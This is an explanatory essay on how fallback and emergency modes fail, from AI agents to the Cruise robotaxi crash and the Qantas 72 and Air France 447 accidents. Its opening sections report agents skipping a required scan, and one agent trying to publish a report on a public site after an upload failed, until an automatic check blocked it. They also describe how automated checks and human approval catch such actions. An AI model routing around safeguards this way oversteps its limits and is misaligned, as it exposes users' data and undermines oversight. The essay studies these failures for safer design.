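# Fallback and emergency modes in autonomous AI agents: how they fail and how to specify, train and test them

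## What fallback modes are and what it would mean for them to be the weakest point

A fallback mode is any way of operating that a system switches to when its normal way is unavailable or looks unsafe. Aircraft, power stations and websites have had such modes for decades. AI agents now have them too. Engineers write some of these modes in advance, and agents improvise others during a task. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by using tools or controlling a machine. Examples include a robotaxi and an assistant that books a train by opening the ticket site, filling in the form and paying.

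Suppose an agent must send a report to an outside service. It has to scan the file for sensitive information, verify that it has authorization, and then upload the file. The scanning service is down, but the upload service runs independently and still works. The agent could wait and try again, use another scanner, or upload the report unscanned. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in situations like this one. Part of the difficulty is that a safe detour and an unsafe one can look identical to the user, since the report arrives either way. Ma and colleagues also treat stopping as the correct result when no safe route remains, although an evaluation that counted only finished tasks would score it as a failure.

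Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar real case. When a report failed to upload to one of the company's internal drives, its model Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the publication and referred the decision to the user.

### Terms

The word "fallback" has several meanings. In Ewerlof's *Fallback*, which is about web services, failover means switching to a second solution of the same type, such as a spare server, while fallback means switching to a different type of solution that keeps the essential function going. For example, the staff of an online shop phoned customers when the ordering system broke. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents cope with accumulating trouble, counts a retry or an alternative route as fallback only if it still moves the task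 forward, and it excludes calling for a human. By that standard, an agent that halts and reports the broken scanner has not fallen back. This definition is too narrow for questions of safety, because stopping is one of the options whose risks need comparing. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the tendency of language models to repeat themselves or invent facts when they are uncertain.

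A degraded mode is a fallback mode in which the system keeps working with fewer sensors, tools, functions or protections. For example, Windows Safe Mode starts a faulty PC with a limited set of features. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has a term for nearly the same idea, *fail soft*, which means selectively shutting down non-essential functions. An emergency mode is a fallback mode that a system enters because harm seems imminent, often with faster decisions or wider permissions, as when an ambulance turns on its lights and sirens.

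The trigger is the condition, rule or judgement that causes the system to switch modes. In a smoke alarm, it is a certain density of smoke. An agent's trigger can be much vaguer. For example, the agent might read an error message and conclude that its usual method is unavailable. A protection is a limit or check that prevents a harmful action, such as the switch that cuts the power when someone opens a microwave door. In the opening case, the protection is the scan. A safe state is the condition a system tries to reach when it cannot continue. For a lift, that might be standing at the nearest floor with the doors open.

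When a check stops working, a fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system lets it through. A cash machine fails closed if it pays out nothing when it cannot reach the bank. Ewerlof once worked on a news site whose paywall failed open. If the site could not verify who had paid, it let everyone read the articles, and the company accepted the lost revenue.

Neither choice is always the safer one. NIST's *fail safe* entry describes a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life, even if that allows a security breach. Its *fail secure* entry describes one that keeps the system secure, even if some damage follows. The two can conflict. An electric lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a burning building, but it also lets thieves in. *Code Orange*, the internet company Cloudflare's account of its repairs after two global outages in late 2025,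 shows engineers choosing case by case. If a new configuration is unreadable, Cloudflare's systems first try the last one that worked. If that is missing too, the choice depends on whether reduced service is better than none. The filter that detects bots now fails open, because Cloudflare would rather serve customers' traffic unfiltered than take their sites down.

A system can fail open even when one of its components fails closed. In the opening case, the broken scanner never passes the file, so on its own it fails closed. But if the upload service accepts files without requiring a scan result, an agent that bypasses the scanner makes the whole workflow fail open.

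### What changes at the switch

A switch into fallback can change four things, separately or together.

Switching to a fallback mode can remove protections, as in the unscanned upload. The best-known example from aviation is Air France 447, the airliner that lost its automatic stall protection in 2009 when its speed sensors iced up. The aircraft's designers had planned for the protection to turn off in that situation, but the unscanned upload was unplanned, which makes it harder to find in advance.

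A fallback mode can shorten deliberation. Ambulance crews on an urgent call may speed and run red lights, and the review *Medical fitness to drive, emergency service vehicles and crash risk* points out that speeding leaves less time to steer away or stop. The example also involves wider permissions, since the driver would not normally run a red light.

Aviation law widens permitted actions more formally. eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US federal regulation, lets a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action break any rule in that part of the code, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must report the deviation if asked. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilot of a drone the same latitude. Computer engineers call their version break-glass access. It grants extra permission in an emergency, is meant to be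 rare, and is logged and later reviewed. Cloudflare protects its infrastructure with its own security products, so an outage could lock its engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. The company has since built backup routes into 18 key services.

Finally, control can pass to someone else. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automatic check reviews each action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, approval passes to the user. This fallback may be less strict than the automatic check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89 percent of them. Testers who had already seen fifty or more prompts caught only about 5 percent.

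Those testers were working on an artificial project and had less to lose than someone working on their own code. A prompt that appears after three blocks is also unusual, and people may read it more carefully than the fiftieth routine one. Users of Claude Code, for example, reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The figures are still evidence against assuming that a fallback is safe because it hands control to a human, though they don't settle how well people do when that happens.

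All four changes can make a system more dangerous, but a fallback can also narrow what the system may do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when automatic checks flag a request to a Fable model, for instance about building malware, a less capable model usually answers instead and the user sees a notice. Attempts to extract the Fable model's hidden reasoning fail without any fallback. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, restricts the system more. If a signature is invalid, a mission has expired or the authorization software throws an error, the robot rejects every ordinary action. It can then make only a small set of pre-approved moves, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a human for help. The design also forbids bypassing a crashed authorization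 component to execute the language model's raw command.

A robot in that condition can do much less than before, but it may well be in its safest mode. The drawback is lower availability, because a clock error or a lost network connection can now halt the mission. How dangerous a fallback is therefore depends on its design.

### Two meanings of "weakest"

Fallback modes are still suspect because they run rarely, which keeps their faults hidden, and because they run when something has already gone wrong. Ewerlof warns that automation in a rarely used fallback gets little testing and can create false confidence. But the claim that fallback is a system's weakest point could mean either that an hour in fallback brings more harm than an hour in any other mode, or that fallback accounts for more of the total harm than any other mode does.

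In ambulances, the emergency mode looks like the weak point by crash rate, but not by share of fatal crashes. *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke* notes that the crash rate on the trip to hospital more than doubles when the crew uses lights and sirens, while earlier studies found the time savings to be marginal. Yet Graham, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Ground Ambulance Crash Data From 2012 to 2018*, found that only 28 percent of fatal ambulance crashes in the United States, and about 36 percent of crashes with injuries, happened with lights and sirens active. If the mode includes everything the records class as emergency use, its share of fatal crashes rises to 45.7 percent. *Medical fitness to drive* cites a finding that most emergency-vehicle crashes occur under lights and sirens, but for fatal crashes of American ambulances the figures of Graham and colleagues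 deserve more weight because they come from a national census of such crashes.

Rate and share can also agree. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts landing at 1 percent of the time on a 90-minute flight and 35 percent of fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Cruise takes up 57 percent of the time and accounts for 10 percent of the accidents. A minute of landing is therefore about 200 times as likely to produce a fatal accident as a minute of cruise. The ratio is rough because the counts are small, eleven accidents in landing and three in cruise, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

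A short formula connects the two meanings. Let q be the share of operating time that a system spends in fallback, and let h_normal and h_fallback be the expected number of harmful events per hour in each mode. Then

total hazard = (1 − q)·h_normal + q·h_fallback

The rate claim compares h_fallback with h_normal. The share claim compares the two whole terms, and so it also depends on q.

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots spends 0.2 percent of its time in fallback, and causes harm once in a million hours of normal operation and once in a thousand hours of fallback. Over a million hours, the operator should expect about one harmful event in the 998,000 normal hours and two in the 2,000 fallback hours. About two thirds of the expected harm would therefore occur during fallback.

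If the fleet instead spends only 0.01 percent of its time in fallback and nothing else changes, fallback causes only about 9 percent of the expected harm, even though an hour in fallback is still a thousand times as dangerous as a normal one. At these rates, the two modes contribute equally when q is close to 0.1 percent. Rarity alone therefore doesn't justify a bad fallback. Ewerlof reasons that a fallback can give poor value for money because it runs so seldom, which is sensible for a news site. Where people can get hurt, whether a poor fallback is acceptable depends on the product of q and h_fallback, and an operator who has measured neither cannot know whether it is.

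A designer can also use the formula to see which changes would reduce the total hazard most. With q at 0.2 percent, halving either h_fallback or the time spent in fallback removes about a third of the total hazard, while halving h_normal removes about a sixth. In practice the terms are not independent. For example, a more sensitive trigger raises q but may also lower h_normal, because it moves some of the most dangerous hours out of normal operation.

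For software agents, harm per run or per action is a better measure than harm per hour, because fallback may last only the second it takes to upload a file. The formula otherwise stays the same. Harm that appears elsewhere or later is a harder problem. Ambulances have what researchers call a wake effect, in which other vehicles crash as traffic starts moving again after the ambulance has passed. A count of crashes that involve an ambulance misses these. Similarly, a leak from an unscanned file may be discovered weeks after the agent has gone back to normal work.

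### Harder conditions

Even a reliably measured high h_fallback would not show that the fallback is at fault. Systems enter fallback when a sensor has failed, the weather has turned bad or a service is down, and those hours would be worse than average whatever the system did. This is confounding, and it also affects Boeing's landing figures, because aircraft have to be low and slow to land.

A fallback should be compared with what would have happened in the same hours if the system had carried on as normal or used some other fallback. In the invented fleet, two harmful events occurred during 2,000 hours of fallback. If carrying on with a broken sensor would have caused harm once in a hundred hours, the operator would have faced twenty events, so the fallback prevented nine tenths of the harm in those hours, though it still accounts for two thirds of the fleet's remaining harm. If carrying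 on would have caused harm only once in ten thousand hours, the switch made those hours ten times as dangerous, but the accident log would look the same.

The bias can also run the other way. *Medical fitness to drive* mentions a suggestion that drivers concentrate harder on an emergency run. If so, the crash figures understate how dangerous that way of driving would be for a driver paying ordinary attention.

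To separate a fallback's effect from that of the conditions it operates under, testers need a baseline and a test that holds those conditions fixed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, agents acted without a required protection in 49.4 percent of runs where the researchers made the protective service fail, but also in 33.5 percent of runs where nothing was broken.

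## Deciding that something is wrong: false alarms and mistaken diagnoses

Every fallback starts with a trigger that relies on incomplete evidence. A smoke alarm can miss a fire, or it can go off because of burnt toast. It can also correctly detect a fire, which the cook then makes worse by throwing water on burning oil.

A missed emergency lets a failure continue, while a false alarm disrupts a system that was working properly. If an agent detects a real emergency but misdiagnoses it, it starts a response meant for a different emergency, which may be worse than no response. An agent makes this mistake when it treats a refusal of permission as a technical fault. It has correctly detected that it is blocked, but it is wrong to look for a workaround. Making the trigger more sensitive reduces missed emergencies but increases false alarms, and it does not improve the diagnosis.

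### When switching pays

Suppose a system is partway through a task. Let p be the probability that its normal course will fail, r the chance that intervening rescues a run that would have failed, and d the chance that intervening ruins a run that would have succeeded. Intervening changes the probability of success by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p·(r + d) > d, so intervening pays only when

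p > d/(r + d)

Suppose intervening rescues 30% of the runs that would otherwise fail (r = 0.3) and ruins 10% of the runs that would otherwise succeed (d = 0.1). The threshold is then 0.1/0.4, so intervening in every run helps overall only if more than 25% of them would otherwise fail. If 400 of 1,000 runs would fail, intervening in all 1,000 rescues 120 and ruins 60, for a net gain of 60. If only 100 would fail, it rescues 30 and ruins 90, for a net loss of 60. If 250 would fail, it rescues 75 and ruins 75, for no net change.

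When an alarm prompts the intervention, p should be the probability of failure given that the alarm has sounded. This probability can be low even if the alarm is accurate. Suppose an alarm sounds in 95 percent of runs that are failing and 5 percent of runs that are not. If one run in ten fails, an alarm means a 68 percent chance of failure, far above the threshold. If one run in a thousand fails, 100,000 runs produce 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. The chance of failure after an alarm is then less than 2 percent, and intervening would do more harm than good.

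The rule treats all failures as equally bad, which is rarely right where safety is at stake. If an unrescued failure is k times as bad as a ruined run, the threshold becomes d/(k·r + d). With k at 100 and the same r and d, the threshold drops to about 0.3 percent, so the agent should now act on the alarm it could previously ignore. People tolerate smoke alarms that are mostly set off by cooking for the same reason.

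### Interrupting agents that would have succeeded

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) used the unweighted rule in *The Intervention Paradox* to explain why an accurate failure detector can make agents worse. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict, as an agent worked, whether its run would fail. On tasks not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it would rate a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful one 94 percent of the time. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60 percent, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

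On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, intervening did not raise the success rate of any of the three agents. GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 percentage points, and Qwen-3-8B lost 2 to 7. MiniMax-M2.1 fell 26 points, from 64 percent to about 38 percent, even with the least harmful version of the intervention. On GAIA, a test of general assistant work, MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 30 points, though on only 30 tasks.

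Much of this harm came from the interruption itself. Qwen answered 57 percent of the HotPotQA questions correctly when left alone, 51 percent when the critic chose when to interrupt, and 49 percent when Vasudev and colleagues interrupted it equally often but at random. The damage arose in the first steps of a run, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the correct name at once, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered more interventions until the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of questions MiniMax never answered rose from 3 to 46 percent.

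One round of 100 questions shows how the rule works. Qwen alone got 58 right. With the critic, it recovered 7 of its 42 failures (r = 0.17) and lost 11 of its 58 successes (d = 0.19), which put the threshold at 0.53. The failure rate of 0.42 was below that, and the score fell by four. When applied to known results, the rule only restates whether the score rose or fell, because the failure rate exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber losses. It becomes a prediction when someone estimates the rates on a small sample and applies them to later tasks.

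Vasudev and colleagues therefore propose a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention. They tried this on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores at which Qwen usually fails. In the pilot, the failure rate was 89 percent, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent, which puts the threshold at 82 percent. The rule predicted a small gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen's success rate rose from 5.8 to 8.6 percent with the better-performing warning.

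This is a sensible test, but the evidence for it is thin. Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks in each pass, so the estimate of d depends on a handful of runs. The study's pooled counts are also hard to reconcile with its success rates. GLM's counts are 58 rescues and 13 ruined runs across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a clear gain, yet GLM improved on neither benchmark. The measured falls in success are more trustworthy than each agent's reported rescue and ruin rates.

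The researchers calculate that even a critic with perfect foresight, intervening only in runs that were going to fail, would have raised scores on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points. More specific warnings did not reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote a short explanation suited to the task and the flagged action, Qwen scored 54 percent, up from 50 with the generic warning but still below the 57 it reached alone. MiniMax dropped from 37 percent to 25. The rates depend on the response as well as the agent, so a system with several possible responses also has to choose the right one.

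### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what happened next, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the report with a Californian regulator. Koopman (2024) pieced together the report's timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Stanford CIS (2024) cautions that the report is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and Koopman recommends assuming that the account favours Cruise as far as possible. The report's findings against Cruise are therefore more credible than those in its favour, such as the conclusion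 that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too.

The Nissan struck the woman at about 22 miles per hour. The Cruise software had been tracking both the Nissan and the woman, but its planning did not account for a collision between them. About a second after the collision, its tracking of the woman became intermittent. She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before it reached her. If the car had braked at that instant, it would just have avoided her. It started to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

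Its left front wheel ran over her, and 1.8 seconds after the impact the car stopped with her underneath. Koopman estimates that it set off again about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that one part of the software detected collisions and chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended on the location and severity of the impact and on who or what was involved. The software wrongly classified this impact as a collision with the side of the car, so it chose to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she was injured but survived.

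The car stopped because of another mistaken diagnosis. Her body was resisting its movement, and one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu's notes on the investigation that Cruise commissioned, the software attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel-speed sensor and ended the manoeuvre early. It could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The sensor had not failed, but the harm done by a wrong diagnosis depends on the response attached to it. Here the prescribed response was to stop, which was what the situation called for.

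A more accurate estimate of the woman's position could have kept the car still. Exponent identified the false side collision as the root cause of the second movement and traced it partly to an error in estimating where she was. Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because after a collision the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. A correct map might also have kept the car still. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software did not accept the spot.

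Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car's final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. Koopman adds that the system had recently tracked her as another vehicle struck her a few feet away, and had then lost her. He thinks this alone should have required a remote operator's approval before the car moved. Operators connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. If it had waited, they could have looked at the scene first, though we can't know how quickly they would have understood it.

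The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip. Koopman objects to the name because the standard that defines it does not require the risk to be the lowest possible. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car.

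There is a case for pulling over, since stalled robotaxis had blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suspects that the resulting criticism influenced Cruise's design. But in the first seconds after hitting something, the car may have a person under it. If dragging a person is ten thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, driving off at once is the better choice only when the chance of this is below about one in ten thousand, and a system that has just lost track of a pedestrian cannot establish that the chance is that low.

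Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rate is low mainly because few collisions involve a person lying in front of the car, so it is little evidence of how well the software handled those that did. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation, its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had gone out of business.

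### Qantas flight 72

Unlike the Cruise software, which misread a real emergency, the flight computers of an Airbus A330 responded to one that did not exist. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, calm weather when its nose dropped abruptly. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its final report, *In-flight upset*, in 2011.

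The false emergency began with wrong readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit, and they can override the pilot. Three units on the aircraft each supplied a reading. Two minutes before the dive, one of them started sending occasional wildly wrong values, or spikes, labelled as valid.

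The computers had a filter for such errors. They normally used the average of readings 1 and 2, but if either strayed too far from the middle value of the three, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. When that period ended, they accepted the next values of readings 1 and 2 without comparing them with reading 3 or applying their usual limit on how fast the result could change. If another spike was present at that moment, it passed through the filter.

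Airbus's simulations reproduced the dive with a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a correct one of 2.3, which average about 26. At that angle, the stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees, while a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its altitude, and it dived again, less steeply, within three minutes.

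A bigger error would have done less damage, because an average above 30 degrees would have switched the system to a degraded mode without stall protection. The command would then have been 6 degrees instead of 10.

The other two units were working normally, so the aircraft already had evidence that it was not stalling. The captain had worked this out before the dive. His display was fluctuating and the cockpit was sounding both stall and overspeed warnings, so he checked the first officer's display and the standby instruments and flew by those instead. ATSB lists software checks that could have done something similar, such as limiting how fast each reading may change or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It acknowledges that these are easier to identify in hindsight. ATSB also notes that the dive was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the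 A330 and the related A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards.

The crew could have prevented the dive only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit, and they received no message instructing them to do that. By the time the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, Airbus had issued a procedure for it. The pilots switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft didn't dive. This doesn't prove that the procedure prevented a dive, because in 2006 the fault had lasted for half an hour without affecting the flight path.

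### Different errors, different remedies

Qantas 72 would not have dived if its computers had used a stricter trigger, comparing the readings once more at the end of the holding period. They sampled the data 25 times a second, so at cruising altitude they had time to wait for several more readings.

The car in San Francisco was right to stop after the impact, so a stricter collision trigger would not have helped the woman. After stopping, it should have chosen a response that was safe under every diagnosis it could not yet rule out. Staying still for a few seconds is acceptable after a side collision and essential if someone is under the car, whereas pulling over is acceptable only after a side collision.

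The threshold rule works for both cases if designers apply it to each response separately. For Qantas 72, p was close to zero because the aircraft was in no danger of stalling, so pushing the nose down could only do harm. In the Cruise crash, p was high, but the car responded by pulling over, which caused further injury that staying still would have prevented.

The time available also affects how much evidence each action should require. A car has to start braking for a person who lands in the road on weak evidence, because waiting uses up the distance it needs to stop. A car that has stopped after a collision loses little by waiting for stronger evidence before it moves off. The Cruise car took half a second to start braking after the woman landed in its lane, but only a twentieth of a second to drive on after it had stopped on top of her.

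## How an aircraft lost its stall protection when its sensors failed

On Qantas flight 72, the stall protection kept running on false data and put the aircraft into a dive. Less than eight months later, on 1 June 2009, the computers of another Airbus A330 detected that their speed data was wrong and switched the protection off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Designing a protection to switch off more readily makes the first kind of accident less likely but the second more likely.

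The aircraft was Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months after the crash, and its *Final Report* (2012) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

A330 pilots steer with sidesticks that send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Airbus calls each set of rules for this calculation a "control law". The laws differ in how the computers respond to the stick and in which protections apply.

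| Law | Pulling or pushing the stick | Moving the stick sideways | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets the load factor (lift relative to weight) | Sets the rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Sets the load factor | Sets the rate of roll | Fewer limits, and a stall warning instead of stall protection |
| Alternate 2 | Sets the load factor | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Fewer limits, and a stall warning instead of stall protection |
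| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | Moves the control surfaces directly | No limits, only a stall warning |

In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, because the computers keep the angle of attack below the stalling value. In alternate law, the same pull can stall it, and the pilot has to respond to a synthetic voice saying "stall", a cricket sound and a warning light.

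The computers drop out of normal law when their data fails certain checks. They normally use the middle of three speed readings. If one reading strays too far from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree by too much, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which can happen when ice blocks several probes at once. Comparing three sensors protects against the failure of one, but not against weather that affects all three.

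Ice did not disable the sensors that measure angle of attack, but the computers also need the speed to interpret that angle, because the stall warning should sound at a smaller angle when the aircraft flies faster. In cruise, the warning threshold is only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. On flight 447, falsely low speeds probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, which cut the first stall warnings short. The ice therefore took away the speed display, the stall protection and part of the stall warning within a few seconds.

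### From cruise to stall

Shortly after 2:00 (all times are UTC), the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, and the other had 4,479. They were flying at 35,000 feet, at night, through the edge of a band of tropical storms.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably entered the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure, faster than the heaters could melt them. The aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying took the controls, moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and pulled it back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice.

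At 2:10:16 his colleague announced that they had lost the speed readings, and then that the aircraft was in alternate law. He read out messages from the warning screen, noticed that they were climbing and told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot flying pushed forward, but not enough to stop the climb. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), an interim account, puts the peak rate of climb at 7,000 feet per minute and the rate after this correction at 700. At 2:10:49 the aircraft's roll was under control, its nose was about 6 degrees up and its angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. It was higher and slower than before but was not stalled.

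Two seconds later the stall warning started again, and this time it lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up, when only lowering it would have helped. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012) notes that this resembles the response pilots usually learn for a stall warning at low altitude, where the engines have power to spare. Because he kept pulling, the automatic trim turned the horizontal part of the tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up within about a minute. The aircraft reached 38,000 feet and began to fall.

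The captain returned at 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle of attack was over 40 degrees. At almost the same moment the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The stall had reduced all three measured speeds to below 60 knots, and when that happens the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid, because slow airflow can give false readings.

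This reversed the meaning of the warning. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he then pulled up and it stopped. BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain entered the cockpit, so this fault may not have changed the outcome. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

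### The data came back, but normal law did not

The left display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds, and the right display for at most 61 seconds. The right display stayed wrong longer than necessary because the pilot in the left seat, trying to help, switched it to another source just as its own source was about to recover.

By 2:10:46, five seconds before the continuous stall warning began, two of the three speed sources were correct and agreed with each other. But the aircraft remained in alternate law until it hit the water. If normal law had returned at 2:10:46 with its stall protection working, the pilot should not have been able to stall the aircraft by pulling back on the stick.

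An automatic return to normal law would have had its own risks. BEA studied thirteen other flights on which A330s or the related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. On two of them, the crew re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. Ice can affect several sensors in the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they have recovered. Alternate law lasted until landing on twelve of the flights, and on the other the system returned to normal law.

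Rejecting the air data also limited another fallback. The A330 has a control law for extreme attitudes, such as a bank of more than 125 degrees, that stops automatic trimming. Without the air data, only the motion sensors could trigger this law, and their readings never met the conditions.

### How earlier crews coped

All thirteen flights stayed within the aircraft's safe flight limits. The autopilot disconnected on every one, and the stall warning sounded on nine. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning. Speed readings were continuously invalid for up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on flight 447.

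BEA found no sign that any of these crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots turn off the automatic systems and hold a fixed nose angle and thrust setting. The right combination of angle and thrust keeps an aircraft at a safe speed, so this fallback works without the failed sensors. Pilots are meant to know the first steps by heart so that they can stabilise the aircraft before they understand the fault. Four of the thirteen crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. They mostly held a cruising attitude or descended, which was good enough.

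Before the accident, these results had made the risk look smaller than it was. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up, but they concluded that the risk was under control because a procedure existed and no earlier flight had strayed far from its path. However, the crews on those flights had got through safely without using the procedure. Thirteen flights without an accident are also too few to show that a failure is safe. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of crashing, all thirteen would end safely about a quarter of the time.

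Another flight, by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, came closer to what happened on flight 447. After at least two probes iced up on the A330, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. Both this crew and the crew of flight 447 pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, but they responded differently to the stall warning.

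### What the mode change did, and what the pilots did

BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with the same turbulence but nobody touching the controls. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left while its pitch and altitude changed only slightly. The actual aircraft climbed because the pilot pulled back on the controls, not because of the fallback mode.

This is the strongest evidence that the pilot's inputs were decisive, and the thirteen other flights support it. Other crews had entered alternate law in cruise and survived without much skill or insight. But the same pull in normal law would not have stalled the aircraft. The accident required both the degraded mode and the pilot's inputs, so there is no good way to say which contributed more.

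Besides removing the stall protection, alternate 2 makes the stick move the roll surfaces directly, so the pilot had to learn a new roll response while the aircraft was already rolling. BEA attributes his side-to-side stick movements partly to this. A conventional aircraft tends to drop its nose as it slows, so a pilot has to pull harder and harder to stall it. An A330 in alternate law has no such tendency, and if it has too little thrust to hold its speed, it can drift into a stall with nobody touching the stick. Regulators had accepted this behaviour because the stall protection made it harmless, but the behaviour remained when the protection switched off.

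The displays made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected a sudden drop in several speed readings, but the crew got no message about it. The screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilot flying to fear the aircraft was going too fast. Later he said he thought they had speed, and he reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

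Meanwhile the flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. The autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them, but the bars return by themselves. When the bars came back just before the long stall warning, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed them. The procedure, which nobody used, includes switching the bars off.

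BEA considers surprise at the disconnection normal for any crew and thinks it can account for the size of the pilot's first inputs. It finds it harder to explain why he kept pulling back. BEA offers several possibilities, including that he was absorbed in controlling the roll, or that he was half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted to make earlier to get above the clouds. The recordings don't show which is right. It is also unclear whether he noticed the stall warning, since an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it and neither pilot ever mentioned a stall.

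During the previous six months, both copilots had practised in a simulator how to respond to a loss of reliable speed readings. The exercise took place at low altitude, they knew it was coming, and none of the many messages shown on flight 447 appeared. They had also trained for stalls at low altitude, and had expected the warning. Neither had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at cruising height, where the margin before a stall is much smaller.

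Teamwork also broke down. The captain had left without giving clear instructions for crossing the storms, and he had implicitly put the less experienced copilot, who was flying, in charge. The other copilot could not easily see what the pilot flying was doing with the sidestick. He told him to descend but did not give him a target altitude or nose angle. At 2:11:37 he took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so.

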